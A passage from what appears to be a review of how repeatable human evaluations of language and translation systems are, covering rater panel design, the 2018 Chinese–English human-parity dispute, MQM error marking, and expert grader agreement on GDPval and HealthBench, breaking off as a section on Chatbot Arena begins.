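A cheaper solution is to spread the same ratings over more people. The rater term in the formula is r/K only because, on a shared panel, the number of ratings per item, K, is also the total number of people. If 100 people share the work equally, the term becomes r/100, whatever the number of ratings per item. With 500 items and five ratings of each, every person would rate 25 items, and the standard error would fall from 0.140 to 0.051. With 125 items and 20 ratings of each, it would be 0.080. More items are therefore better than more ratings per item, the reverse of the result for a shared panel. Recruiting and training 100 people costs more than training five, and each person gets less practice,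 so this isn't always possible. But a team that treats "more than ten raters per item" as a rule could pay twelve people to rate everything when five ratings per item from a pool of 100 people would have worked better.

The best design also depends on what "repeatable" means. In a rerun with the original items and new raters, as in ReproNLP, item variation affects both runs equally, so only the terms with r and e can make the results differ. In the invented example, two runs would typically differ by 0.19 with five raters, 0.10 with 20 and 0.07 with 50. The design with 50 items would therefore be the easiest to reproduce, although the one with 125 items gives more information about how the systems would do on new questions.

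### Three raters and eight systems

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) applied this kind of analysis to their own benchmark and found that it undermined their leaderboard. Eight language models had summarised the emotion of each of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers each scored every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings.

Sadab and Sakhawat first averaged the three ratings of each output and tested the differences between models across sentences, and 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When they instead treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, no pair differed significantly. The raters' disagreement about which models were better was larger than the differences between the models' average scores. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of the three cases, although the paper's abstract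 says it always did. Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another.

The raters seem to have had different standards. One gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, another gave slightly more, and the third showed no clear preference for length. r measures this sort of variation. From the published figures, r for a pair of models works out at about 0.14 and e at about 1.3, so the values in the invented example are realistic for a subjective task. With three raters, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.22, and the largest gap in the table of eight models was 0.34.

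Sadab and Sakhawat also calculated how many raters a reliable ranking would need, using a coefficient that compares real differences between systems with measurement error. The coefficient was 0.34 in their study, below the conventional minimum of 0.8. With three raters, even an unlimited number of sentences would raise it only to about 0.35. They estimate that, with the same 290 sentences, they would need 27 raters to reach 0.8.

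That estimate is probably too low. It treats the spread in the models' average scores as real differences in quality, but we would expect disagreement among three raters alone to produce a larger spread. The models may hardly differ in quality, in which case even 27 raters would not produce a reliable ranking. The data don't show that the models are equal either, since a test with only three raters has very little power to detect a difference.

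Published rankings are almost always presented as claims about people in general, so the analysis has to treat the raters as a sample. The original analysis could be defended as a measure of which models these three people prefer, which would be enough for a company whose product had to satisfy three particular editors.

### What the simulations leave out

In the simulations by Homan, Pandita and their colleagues, K is both the number of human ratings and the number of answers from each model, so when K rises from 5 to 50, each model also answers every item 50 times. A team that hires more raters but still collects one answer per item from each model won't get the full benefit that the simulations predict, at least on measures that compare the spread of answers. Total variation makes little sense for a model that always gives the same label. If 70% of people call a comment toxic and the model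 always does, the model's score is 0.6, five times worse than noisy model B's score in the earlier example.

Model B's faults are also random, so majority voting hides them, but it wouldn't hide consistent mistakes. If a model always takes sarcasm for abuse, the majority of its 50 answers will still be wrong, and better gold labels would make that easier to see. For real models, accuracy may therefore benefit more from extra raters than *Forest vs Tree* suggests. The paper acknowledges that it did not explore other kinds of noise.

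Even where a K of 1 is best for telling two models apart, it gives a poor estimate of how good either one is. In the example with one rating and one answer, model A scored 58% on a comment where its usual answer matched the majority's. A team that only needs to know which model is better might accept a poor estimate, but a team that wants to report how often its model agrees with the majority could not.

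Raising K, the number of ratings per item, from 1 to 10 can make a comparison less repeatable if it means cutting the number of items. In one set of simulations based on Toxicity, with 2,500 ratings in total, model A scored better than B on total variation in 86% of runs when K was 1, 77% when it was 10 and 87% when it was 250. On accuracy, A scored better in 86%, 65% and 23% of runs. With 250 ratings per comment there were only ten comments, so A and B probably tied on accuracy in many of those runs.

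Evidence from other methods supports using more than five raters per item, but not necessarily 100. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined how precisely researchers can estimate polarisation, the extent to which raters divide into opposing camps. Its estimates improved quickly at first as raters were added, but only marginally beyond 20 per item. The ReproNLP reruns, which used real raters, also supported panels of seven or more, though the larger panels came from different experiments than the smaller ones.

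The simulations also concern tests in which models and people answer the same question, such as whether a comment is toxic. In most evaluations of chatbots, people rate what the models wrote, and there is no human answer to match. Homan and colleagues describe how to adapt their method to such ratings but report no results. The variance formula applies directly to these ratings. A team can run a small pilot in which every rater judges every item, estimate a, r and e, and work out which design gives the smallest standard error for its budget. With only three or four raters in the pilot, however, the estimate of r will be very uncertain.

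Nobody has yet tested the group's recommended designs on newly collected ratings. *Forest vs Tree* explains that this would require several datasets with more ratings than the designs call for, which was beyond the laboratory's budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measured the stability of rankings using real ratings of translations, but with no more than three ratings per item. In July 2026, Pandita and Homan listed collecting new data to check the predicted values of N and K as future work. The most useful test would run each design with two new panels of raters and count how often both panels chose the same winner.

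## How the choice of raters changed results in machine translation

Machine translation probably has the longest record of repeated human evaluation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster et al., 2021) traces the practice to a 1966 report that proposed judging translations by how intelligible and faithful they were. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has had people judge competing systems since 2006. The participating researchers first scored translations on five-point scales and later ranked them against each other. From 2017, raters scored each translation from 0 to 100. The systems and texts change every year, so one year's evaluation does not repeat another's. But researchers have also had different people judge the same translations again, and the results often changed.

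### A claim of human parity

In March 2018, a Microsoft team reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*). The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine's translations and for human ones. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider to rate how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The team then converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below that worker's average. The best system averaged 0.237 and the human translation 0.220, with at least 1,827 ratings of each.

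The team also repeated its evaluation, running three campaigns on one sample of sentences and one on each of three other samples. The human translation scored higher than that system in five of the six campaigns, though never significantly. Nearly the same 15 workers took part in all three campaigns on the first sample, so those campaigns show that the workers were consistent, but not whether another crowd would agree. On the other three samples, the human translation led by 0.035, 0.104 and 0.075. The average of those leads would be about two standard errors above zero if every rating were independent, so a larger study might well have found a difference.

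Under this definition, parity is also easier to reach with fewer ratings. Hassan and colleagues included translations that people had made by correcting Google Translate's output. In the second and third campaigns on the first sample, the corrected translations did not differ significantly from the best system's output, but they were significantly worse when the team combined all three campaigns.

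### Professional translators and whole articles

Microsoft released its translations and ratings, and two groups published re-evaluations in August 2018. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out that half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and so easier for a machine to translate. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that rating sentences in isolation hid some of the machine's errors. The designs differed in several ways at once.

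| | Hassan and colleagues | Toral and colleagues | Läubli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Bilingual crowd workers | Two professional translators, three language researchers | Professional translators |
| Text shown | One sentence | A sentence and its neighbours | One sentence or a whole article |
| Judgement | Score from 0 to 100 | Ranking of three translations | Choice between two translations |
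| Original language | Half Chinese, half English | Both, analysed separately | Chinese |

Toral and colleagues converted their raters' rankings into scores. For text originally in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's machine translation 1.20, a significant difference. For text originally in English, the machine translation scored higher, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant. They then reanalysed the crowd workers' ratings from the Microsoft study and found that the human translation was also significantly better on the sentences originally in Chinese. Using only those sentences was therefore enough to overturn the parity result, without any new raters.

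The choice of raters seemed to matter as well. On text originally in Chinese, the two professionals put the human translation ahead by 1.05 and the three researchers by 0.38, and only the professionals' gap was significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the researchers. Toral and colleagues concluded that non-experts overlook subtle errors. That is plausible, but with only two professionals and three researchers, personal habits could explain much of the difference.

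Läubli and colleagues asked some professionals which translation was more accurate and others, who did not see the Chinese, which was better English.

| Question | Text shown | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate? | Single sentences | 41.4% | 49.5% | 9.1% |
| More accurate? | Whole articles | 52.0% | 37.0% | 11.0% |
| Better English? | Single sentences | 51.0% | 31.7% | 17.3% |
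| Better English? | Whole articles | 49.5% | 22.0% | 28.5% |

The preference for the human translation was significant in every row except the first. One article, about an app, shows how context can matter. The human translator always gave the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw only one of those sentences could not have noticed the inconsistency.

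The change in the accuracy ratings would be unlikely to arise by chance if the judgements were independent (p ≈ 0.01). But after exclusions, the ratings of sentences came from two people and the ratings of articles from four.

Members of both groups later combined their work and added a second professional translation, which an editor had revised heavily to make it read well. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) found that professionals reading whole articles judged this translation more accurate 50% of the time and the machine's 41% of the time, a difference that was not significant. They preferred the first human translation to the second by 64% to 27%. Whether the machine had reached parity therefore depended on which human translation it was compared with. Showing raters whole articles instead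 of single sentences did not increase the second translation's lead in accuracy over the machine, which was 12 percentage points on sentences and 9 on articles.

### A failed repeat or a changed question

These studies were not failed reruns, because neither group used the original design. Läubli and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their study was "not a direct replication" and that a different result did not necessarily mean either team had made a mistake. Their test of single-sentence accuracy, the part closest to Microsoft's study, also found no significant difference, even though the raters were professionals.

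Microsoft tested whether crowd workers scored human and machine translations of isolated sentences differently. Its critics tested whether professional translators, given more context, preferred human translations of text originally written in Chinese. Both results can be right, but the second test is closer to what most people would mean by "human parity".

In 2019, WMT changed its evaluation to use only original texts and give raters access to the surrounding document. An English–Czech system that had scored significantly higher than the human translation in 2018 now scored significantly lower than a human translation. The texts were also new, so this is another changed test rather than a rerun, but the result supports the critics in a second language pair.

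### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Freitag and colleagues, a team at Google, argued that raters who give a translation a single score are already relying on the errors they notice, so raters should mark those errors. Under the framework the team used, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained rater highlights each error, assigns it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and marks it as major or minor. A major error counts 5 points, most minor errors count 1, and minor punctuation errors count 0.1. A passage too garbled for a rater to pick out individual errors gets 25. Lower scores are better, and a sentence with one major mistranslation and one slightly awkward phrase scores 6. The team tried several weights for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart.

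The researchers applied MQM to ten sets of translations, each produced by a machine or by human translators, from WMT's 2020 campaign in each of two language pairs, English–German and Chinese–English. Six professional translators worked on each language pair, and three of the six rated each segment, usually a sentence. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the method, they also had crowd workers and another six professionals score the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

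The published scores make it possible to count how many pairs of translations came out in the same order as under MQM.

| Ratings compared with MQM | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT campaign | 29 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowd, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 pairs | 27 of 45 pairs |
| Other professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 pairs | 44 of 45 pairs |

Crowd workers produced WMT's Chinese–English ranking, which agreed with the MQM ranking no better than chance. Under MQM, the two human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62 (lower is better), well ahead of the best machine translation at 5.03. The crowd workers had rated only one of the human translations, and they ranked it below all eight machine translations.

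In the last row, two separate groups of professionals used different methods and produced almost the same rankings, so MQM cannot be the main reason the order changed. Its advantage was that it showed larger gaps between similar systems. The crowd used the same 0-to-6 scale as the second group of professionals but agreed less with MQM, especially on Chinese–English, which suggests that the difference came from the raters. However, the crowd rated each segment once and the professionals three times, so some of the crowd's disagreement may be noise. The WMT comparison is harder to interpret because the Chinese–English raters compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese original, and each system had ratings for only some documents.

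The rankings of one English–German translation show that the rater groups differed in taste or skill. Linguists had produced this translation by paraphrasing an existing human one as freely as they could. It came last in the WMT ratings and fifth with the crowd, but both groups of professionals placed it third, behind only the other two human translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

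The study calls MQM a "platinum standard", but MQM is based on professionals' judgement. Most readers may prefer different translations from the ones professionals like, and the study did not test whether they do.

### Measuring whether a ranking is stable

Even trained raters differ in how strict they are. In the Chinese–English MQM data, the strictest rater's average score was 6.27 and the most lenient rater's was 3.50, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst machine systems. Some of the difference between raters comes from the documents each one received. This difference did not distort the ranking much, because each rater scored all ten translations of every document they received.

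*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, by Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google, tested how much such choices matter. It used MQM ratings from WMT's 2022 campaign, again made by professional translators.

| | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 181 | 181 |
| Systems | 15 | 13 |
| Raters | 7 | 6 |
| Ratings per item | 3 | 3 |

An item here is one system's translation of one document. From these ratings, Riley and colleagues drew smaller sets to simulate many studies with the same design, then compared the studies two at a time:

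stable ranking probability = ordered pairs of studies in which every significant difference in the first has the same direction in the second / all ordered pairs of studies

The difference does not have to be significant in the second study. Suppose study 1 ranks the systems A, B, C and finds only A's lead over C significant, while study 2 ranks them B, A, C and finds B's leads over A and C significant. The pair passes when study 1 is taken first, because A is still ahead of C in study 2. It fails when study 2 is taken first, because B was behind A in study 1. One of the two orders passes, so the stable ranking probability of this design would be 50%.

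The measure is strict, since one reversal among the 105 pairs of English–German systems counts as a failure. But a study that finds no significant differences passes automatically when it comes first, so a design could look stable because it has little statistical power. This probably did not determine the results, because Riley and colleagues tried about a dozen measures, including ordinary rank correlations, and the same designs did best on all of them.

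### Who rates what

Riley and colleagues compared three ways of assigning items to raters. In one, the same rater judged every system's translation of a document. In another, each rater judged equal numbers of translations from every system, but not necessarily of the same documents. In the third, neither rule applied, so one system might by chance get more than its share of strict raters.

Giving each rater all the translations of a document worked best. For English–German, it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with having no rule for assigning translations to raters. Balancing the systems across raters gave much, but generally not all, of the benefit, because it evens out differences in raters' general strictness but not a rater's particular reaction to one text.

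Dividing the workload equally among raters gave more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal shares did so for English–Chinese. The English–Chinese raters agreed less about individual documents (an average rank correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.40 for English–German) but more about the overall ranking (0.85, compared with 0.69). Each of them had rated only one half of the documents, so in the most unequal studies a single rater judged nearly all of each half, and the ranking was much the same whichever two raters these were. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with training to reduce differences between raters. Equal shares are a sensible precaution against one unusual rater, but only one of the two datasets supports them.

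Researchers can also adjust scores after collecting them. The most effective adjustment that Riley and colleagues tried was the one Microsoft's team had used, which subtracts each rater's average from their scores and divides the result by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. It helped most when there was no rule for assigning items to raters, and in English–Chinese it could make up for the lack of one. The gain was usually modest when each rater judged all the translations of a document and the work was evenly divided.

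All these probabilities are likely too high for a real rerun. Each item had only three ratings, so two simulated studies that used one rating per item on the same documents would share about a third of their ratings. Every study also drew on the same six or seven people. The comparisons between designs are more trustworthy than the probabilities.

### One rating per item or more than ten

On a fixed budget, rating each item once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many items twice. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend a single rating per item. Six or seven people shared the work, so this is not a recommendation to use a single rater.

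Their finding does not really conflict with the advice to use more than ten raters per item, because the two serve different purposes. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by their average scores, and for that, rating another document may help more than rating the same one twice. The case for more than ten raters is strongest when a team wants to know how opinions divide on each item, which one rating cannot show. An earlier study cited by Riley and colleagues recommended at least 15 crowd ratings per translation when the goal is to score individual translations accurately.

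Training may explain part of the difference, since ratings from professionals who apply shared definitions of errors should need less averaging than personal opinions. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit non-expert raters. But their raters often disagreed about single documents, so training cannot have removed most of the noise.

The result also depends on what counts as a repeat. Each simulated study in this comparison drew a new set of documents, which favours designs that cover more of them. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that teams often reuse the same test documents. A second rating could be more useful in that case, but they did not test this, or any number of ratings above two.

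### Recent campaigns

WMT now relies on professionals for much of its human evaluation. For the 2025 campaign, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues used MQM for two language pairs and a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for the others (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). In ESA, raters mark errors as major or minor without sorting them into categories, then score the translation from 0 to 100.

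Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested a version of ESA in which raters see several translations of a document on one screen. Professional translators rated nine machine translations and one human translation from English into Japanese, seeing one to four at a time. The researchers ran the whole study twice, with different raters each time.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between raters | Human translation's score | Best machine's score | Human translation's rank |
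|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 75.5 | 80.4 | 5th |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 81.2 | 86.2 | Joint 4th |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 3rd |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 3rd |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations at once, which was fastest and produced the most agreement among raters. The ranking also became slightly more stable, but they measured this by comparing parts of the data with the whole, not by running a new study. The human translation's rise in the ranking may mean that direct comparison exposes machine errors that raters otherwise miss, but the two machines it overtook had led it by at most one point, and the test covered only 97 segments. Two machines scored higher than the professional translator in every version of the test, so the parity dispute of 2018 is a poor guide to how good machine translation is now.

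WMT (2026) planned to use this kind of side-by-side rating for its 2026 campaign and to have people rate almost every submitted system. To limit the cost, it would collect progressively fewer ratings of the weaker systems. That makes sense for finding the best system, but it leaves the order at the bottom less certain. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the published ratings cover 102,060 items from 48 systems. Only 19.2% of segment-system pairs had more than one rating, so in practice WMT mostly follows the advice to spread ratings widely.

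*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, October 2026) measured how well human raters agree, as a baseline for judging AI raters. It covers MQM and ESA ratings from WMT, and MQM ratings that Apple commissioned from a separate pool of professionals for 70 language pairs. Under both methods, agreement on scores for nearly all language pairs was below 0.667, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. For English–Hindi and English–Thai in Apple's data, it was close to zero or negative.

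In WMT's ratings, raters agreed less about minor errors than about major ones. As systems improve, minor errors make up more of the difference between them, so comparisons may become harder to repeat. English to Egyptian Arabic had one of the few high agreement figures, above 0.90, mostly because of a rule that was easy to apply. Raters had to give zero to any translation in standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and about 60% of the translations were in standard Arabic.

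The study can't show which pool or method is more reliable, because the two pools rated different texts and no text received both kinds of rating. A ranking can be stable even when agreement on single passages is low. Riley's English–Chinese raters often disagreed about which systems had done best on a given document, yet they ranked the systems similarly over the whole test.

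## Expert graders on professional and medical tasks

Professional translators ranked systems more consistently than crowd workers did, so specialists might also make ratings of current chatbots repeatable. Two of the best-known tests of this kind come from OpenAI. In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with another professional's. In HealthBench, physicians write the criteria for a good answer, and physicians have also checked whether responses meet them. In both tests, two experts judging the same thing agree only moderately. The overall scores may still be repeatable because they average so many judgements, but little research has tested this directly.

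### How professionals grade GDPval

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other people in the same occupation then graded the results on 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. They saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and gave written reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

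The grading was only partly blind. The team removed model names from the files but did not edit the content, and Grok's responses sometimes included its name.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt against the human's work, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's is better. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂:

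agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders' agreement counts as full if they give the same verdict, half if only one calls a tie, and zero if they prefer different work. Agreement averaged 70.8%.

This figure is not corrected for chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and similar statistics fit these three-step verdicts less well, although Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores. If we ignore ties, two graders who each prefer the model half the time would agree on 50% of comparisons by chance, so 70.8% agreement would mean a kappa of roughly 0.42. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, so kappa was probably lower for models about as good as the professionals. Even with a kappa of 0.42, the average of three graders would have a reliability of only 0.68 under the Spearman–Brown formula, which is too low to settle which of two similar pieces of work is better.

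### How physicians grade HealthBench

HealthBench consists of health conversations in which a model writes the next reply. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion from −10 to 10 points, with negative points for misleading or inaccurate content. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used these lists to grade Google's AI summaries of medical information, found a median of 12 criteria per question. About 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

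An AI grader, GPT-4.1, normally applies the lists. To check its grading, OpenAI had physicians decide whether responses met 34 more general criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one response. Most cases had two physicians and none had more than five.

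The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, and kappa is about 0.37. HealthBench reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and on "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* found a macro-F1 of 0.681 between physicians in a sample of 3,000 graded examples. If two raters mark the same share of criteria as met, kappa equals twice the macro-F1 minus 1, so this score corresponds to a kappa of 0.36.

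Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer version, HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians instead of the general public. It has 525 cases, each with its own criteria written by physicians. In about a third of the cases, physicians were trying to make a model fail.

### What a lead of a few points means

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave these GDPval results:

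| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Assuming these scores came from the 2025 design, with nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, the standard error of the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 would be about 1.2 points if every comparison were independent. It would be about 3.5 points if all nine comparisons on a task always had the same result. The actual standard error also depends on how much the two models tend to do poorly on the same tasks. GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 could therefore easily disappear in a rerun. Its 4.6-point lead over Claude is less likely to disappear, and its 17.6-point lead over Gemini almost certainly would not.

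The same caution applies to HealthBench Professional, where OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports 60.5% for the Sol model, 57.7% for Terra and 55.7% for Luna. If each model's scores on single cases typically differ from its average by 30 points (an assumed figure), and the models' scores are unrelated, the standard error of the gap between two models would be about 1.9 points. Sol's 2.8-point lead over Terra would be about 1.5 standard errors. The lead would be more convincing if the two models tended to do well on the same cases, because the standard error would be smaller.

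Averaging across graders largely cancels out disagreements that point in different directions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their labels, which still means that a physician's rate of marking criteria as met typically differs from the average by 6 or 7 percentage points. Average strictness would vary by about 3 points between panels of five physicians, but by only half a point between panels of 186. GDPval's overall results have similar protection, because three graders in each of 44 occupations is well over 100 people if nobody grades in two. Its results for single occupations lack this protection, since each depends on five tasks and perhaps only a few graders.

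Adding more tasks cannot remove a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for polished slides. It also cannot change the standard of comparison, which in GDPval is one professional's work on each task. Another professional's work could change the result, as in the translation studies. A panel that calls more ties, as one did in the summary reruns, would also raise the win-or-tie rate of every model that often loses narrowly.

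Recent results are also harder to compare. OpenAI's July 2026 table listed GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of GDPval by the company Artificial Analysis that gives models Elo ratings instead of win rates against professionals. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would be expected to win about 44% of contests between the two. OpenAI's announcement of Astra had no GDPval score, according to an October article in EconoTimes (2026).

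### Why experts disagree

Experts disagree about ordinary professional work too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% for borderline abnormalities. The HealthBench paper lists many possible reasons for the disagreement in its data, including ambiguous criteria and conversations, differences in specialty, and physicians' tolerance for risk.

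Most of the disagreement depends on the particular case, and nobody has found a good way to predict it. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in labels to the individual case and treat it as noise in physicians' judgement. This figure overstates the noise because their model has no separate term for the case, so it also includes real differences between responses that physicians agree about. Judging by how often two physicians disagree, noise accounts for closer to 60% of the variation.

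Missing information is one of the few causes of disagreement they could identify. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty in the medical evidence did not raise the odds. A physician who doesn't know a patient's age or other medication has to guess, and two physicians may guess differently. Test designers could supply the missing details, but this would remove only a little of the disagreement, since missing information explains about 3% of its variation.

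The rate at which physicians disagreed did not differ significantly between any two specialties after correction for the number of comparisons. They split on 20.8% of cases in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. Physicians also did not judge cases in their own specialty differently from other cases, but this evidence is weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

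Differences between countries may matter more. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, notes that HealthBench was written in English and does not cover China's clinical guidelines. A physician in Beijing could reasonably reject a criterion that a physician in Boston accepts. High agreement within a panel from one country would not reveal such disagreements.

GDPval's graders also had to weigh one merit against another. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy and following instructions. Two competent accountants could rank the same pair of reports differently because one cares more about a clear table and the other about a small error in it. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work, fix its formatting and avoid wordiness. Formatting probably accounts for much of that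 gain, which is larger than most of the gaps in the April table.

Length can affect scores in a different way, because a longer answer has more chances to mention something on a grading list. For this reason, *InclusionMed* (2026) reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional. In the physicians' own judgements, response length did not predict whether they disagreed with each other, though they might still share a preference for longer answers.

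### Yes-or-no criteria

Splitting an overall judgement into smaller questions can help. A physician asked whether an answer is good has to decide what matters, while one asked whether it tells the patient to call an ambulance mostly has to read carefully. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated evaluator of health assistants that used structured criteria agreed with a panel of six experts at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for one that used general principles. Both figures measure agreement between software and experts, so they don't show that the experts agreed more with each other.

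HealthBench and GDPval do not show a clear advantage for yes-or-no criteria either. Graders agreed about 78% of the time in HealthBench and 71% in GDPval, but the rough kappas of 0.37 and 0.42 suggest that agreement by chance explains the difference. The tasks and graders are too different for a proper comparison. Many of HealthBench's yes-or-no questions also call for an opinion. Three language models classified about 70% of its general criteria as value judgements instead of questions of fact or procedure, and physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more value-judgement language.

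Even if graders agreed on every criterion, the result would depend on who chose the criteria and their weights. Suppose answer A only tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, while answer B doesn't but explains the possible causes and asks about medication. If these criteria are worth 10, 5 and 4 points, A wins by 10 to 9. If another physician had made the ambulance criterion worth 8 points, B would win by 9 to 8 with the same grader judgments.

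Benchmark designers also choose how to add up the points. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to a response that meets too few of them, whereas HealthBench gives credit for each criterion met. A full test of repeatability would therefore need new physicians to write the criteria as well as apply them. A second panel applying the existing criteria would test only the judgements that those criteria leave open.

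### Agreeing on the answer but not the reason

Developers often want to know why a model failed as well as how often. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied this with mathematical word problems in eleven languages. An AI inspector checked each solution for one fault, in which the model identifies a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers of each language judged 179 of these solutions. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but hardly better than chance on whether a wrong answer had this fault (0.093).

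A second set of native speakers showed that the category is clear enough to use. On the 121 wrong answers that both sets classified clearly, they agreed at 0.659. Beesetty then gave the inspector the instructions that the people had received, and its agreement with the second set rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from the wording of the inspector's instructions. Both sets of people had seen the same definition and example, so they might have agreed less with a different example.

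The rule for choosing one reason per failure can also decide the result. Half of the failures showed signs of more than one fault, and the inspector's software recorded whichever it tested for first. Reversing the order of two tests changed which fault was most common in 11 of 12 models.

GDPval's explanations of why models lose may have a similar weakness. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons into categories and allowed only one category per sample. They found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. A report with the wrong layout could fit either category, so these findings are less reliable than the win rates.

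### Grading again with new experts

GDPval includes a partial regrade, in which other experts reviewed the cases that GPT-5 had lost and judged how serious each failure was. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. The form made clear that the original grader had preferred the human's work, which may have discouraged some of the new experts from disagreeing.

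This doesn't mean that GPT-5's score was too low. Its win rate was 39%, so if we ignore ties, it lost 61% of comparisons, and reversing 23% of those losses would turn 14% of all comparisons into wins. New graders with the same general preferences would turn about as many wins into losses, so the win rate would stay about the same. Together, the reversals would affect 28% of comparisons, close to the 29% disagreement between the original graders. But the team regraded only the losses, so nobody can check whether the reversals balance.

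*Does the Citation Matter?* describes its HealthBench check as a replication, but it reran the AI grader on existing physician judgements. Beesetty recruited new people, but as native speakers rather than professional specialists. None of these studies had a new panel of professionals or physicians regrade a whole benchmark. Agreement within an existing panel can't show whether a new panel would agree with it, because everyone on a panel was recruited and instructed in the same way.

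Cost is a serious obstacle to repeating GDPval's human grading. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the average review takes 109 minutes and costs $86 at median wages, so repeating all 1,980 comparisons for one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. A smaller repeat, with three new graders reviewing one attempt at each of 100 tasks, would cost about $26,000 per model. Doing this for two closely matched models would still give some idea of whether their ranking depends on who grades them.

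## Chatbot Arena and rankings built from public votes

Chatbot Arena avoids paying expert graders by letting anyone use leading chatbots for free and asking which of two answers they prefer. The site opened in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and changed its name to Arena in January 2026. On 22 November, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard.

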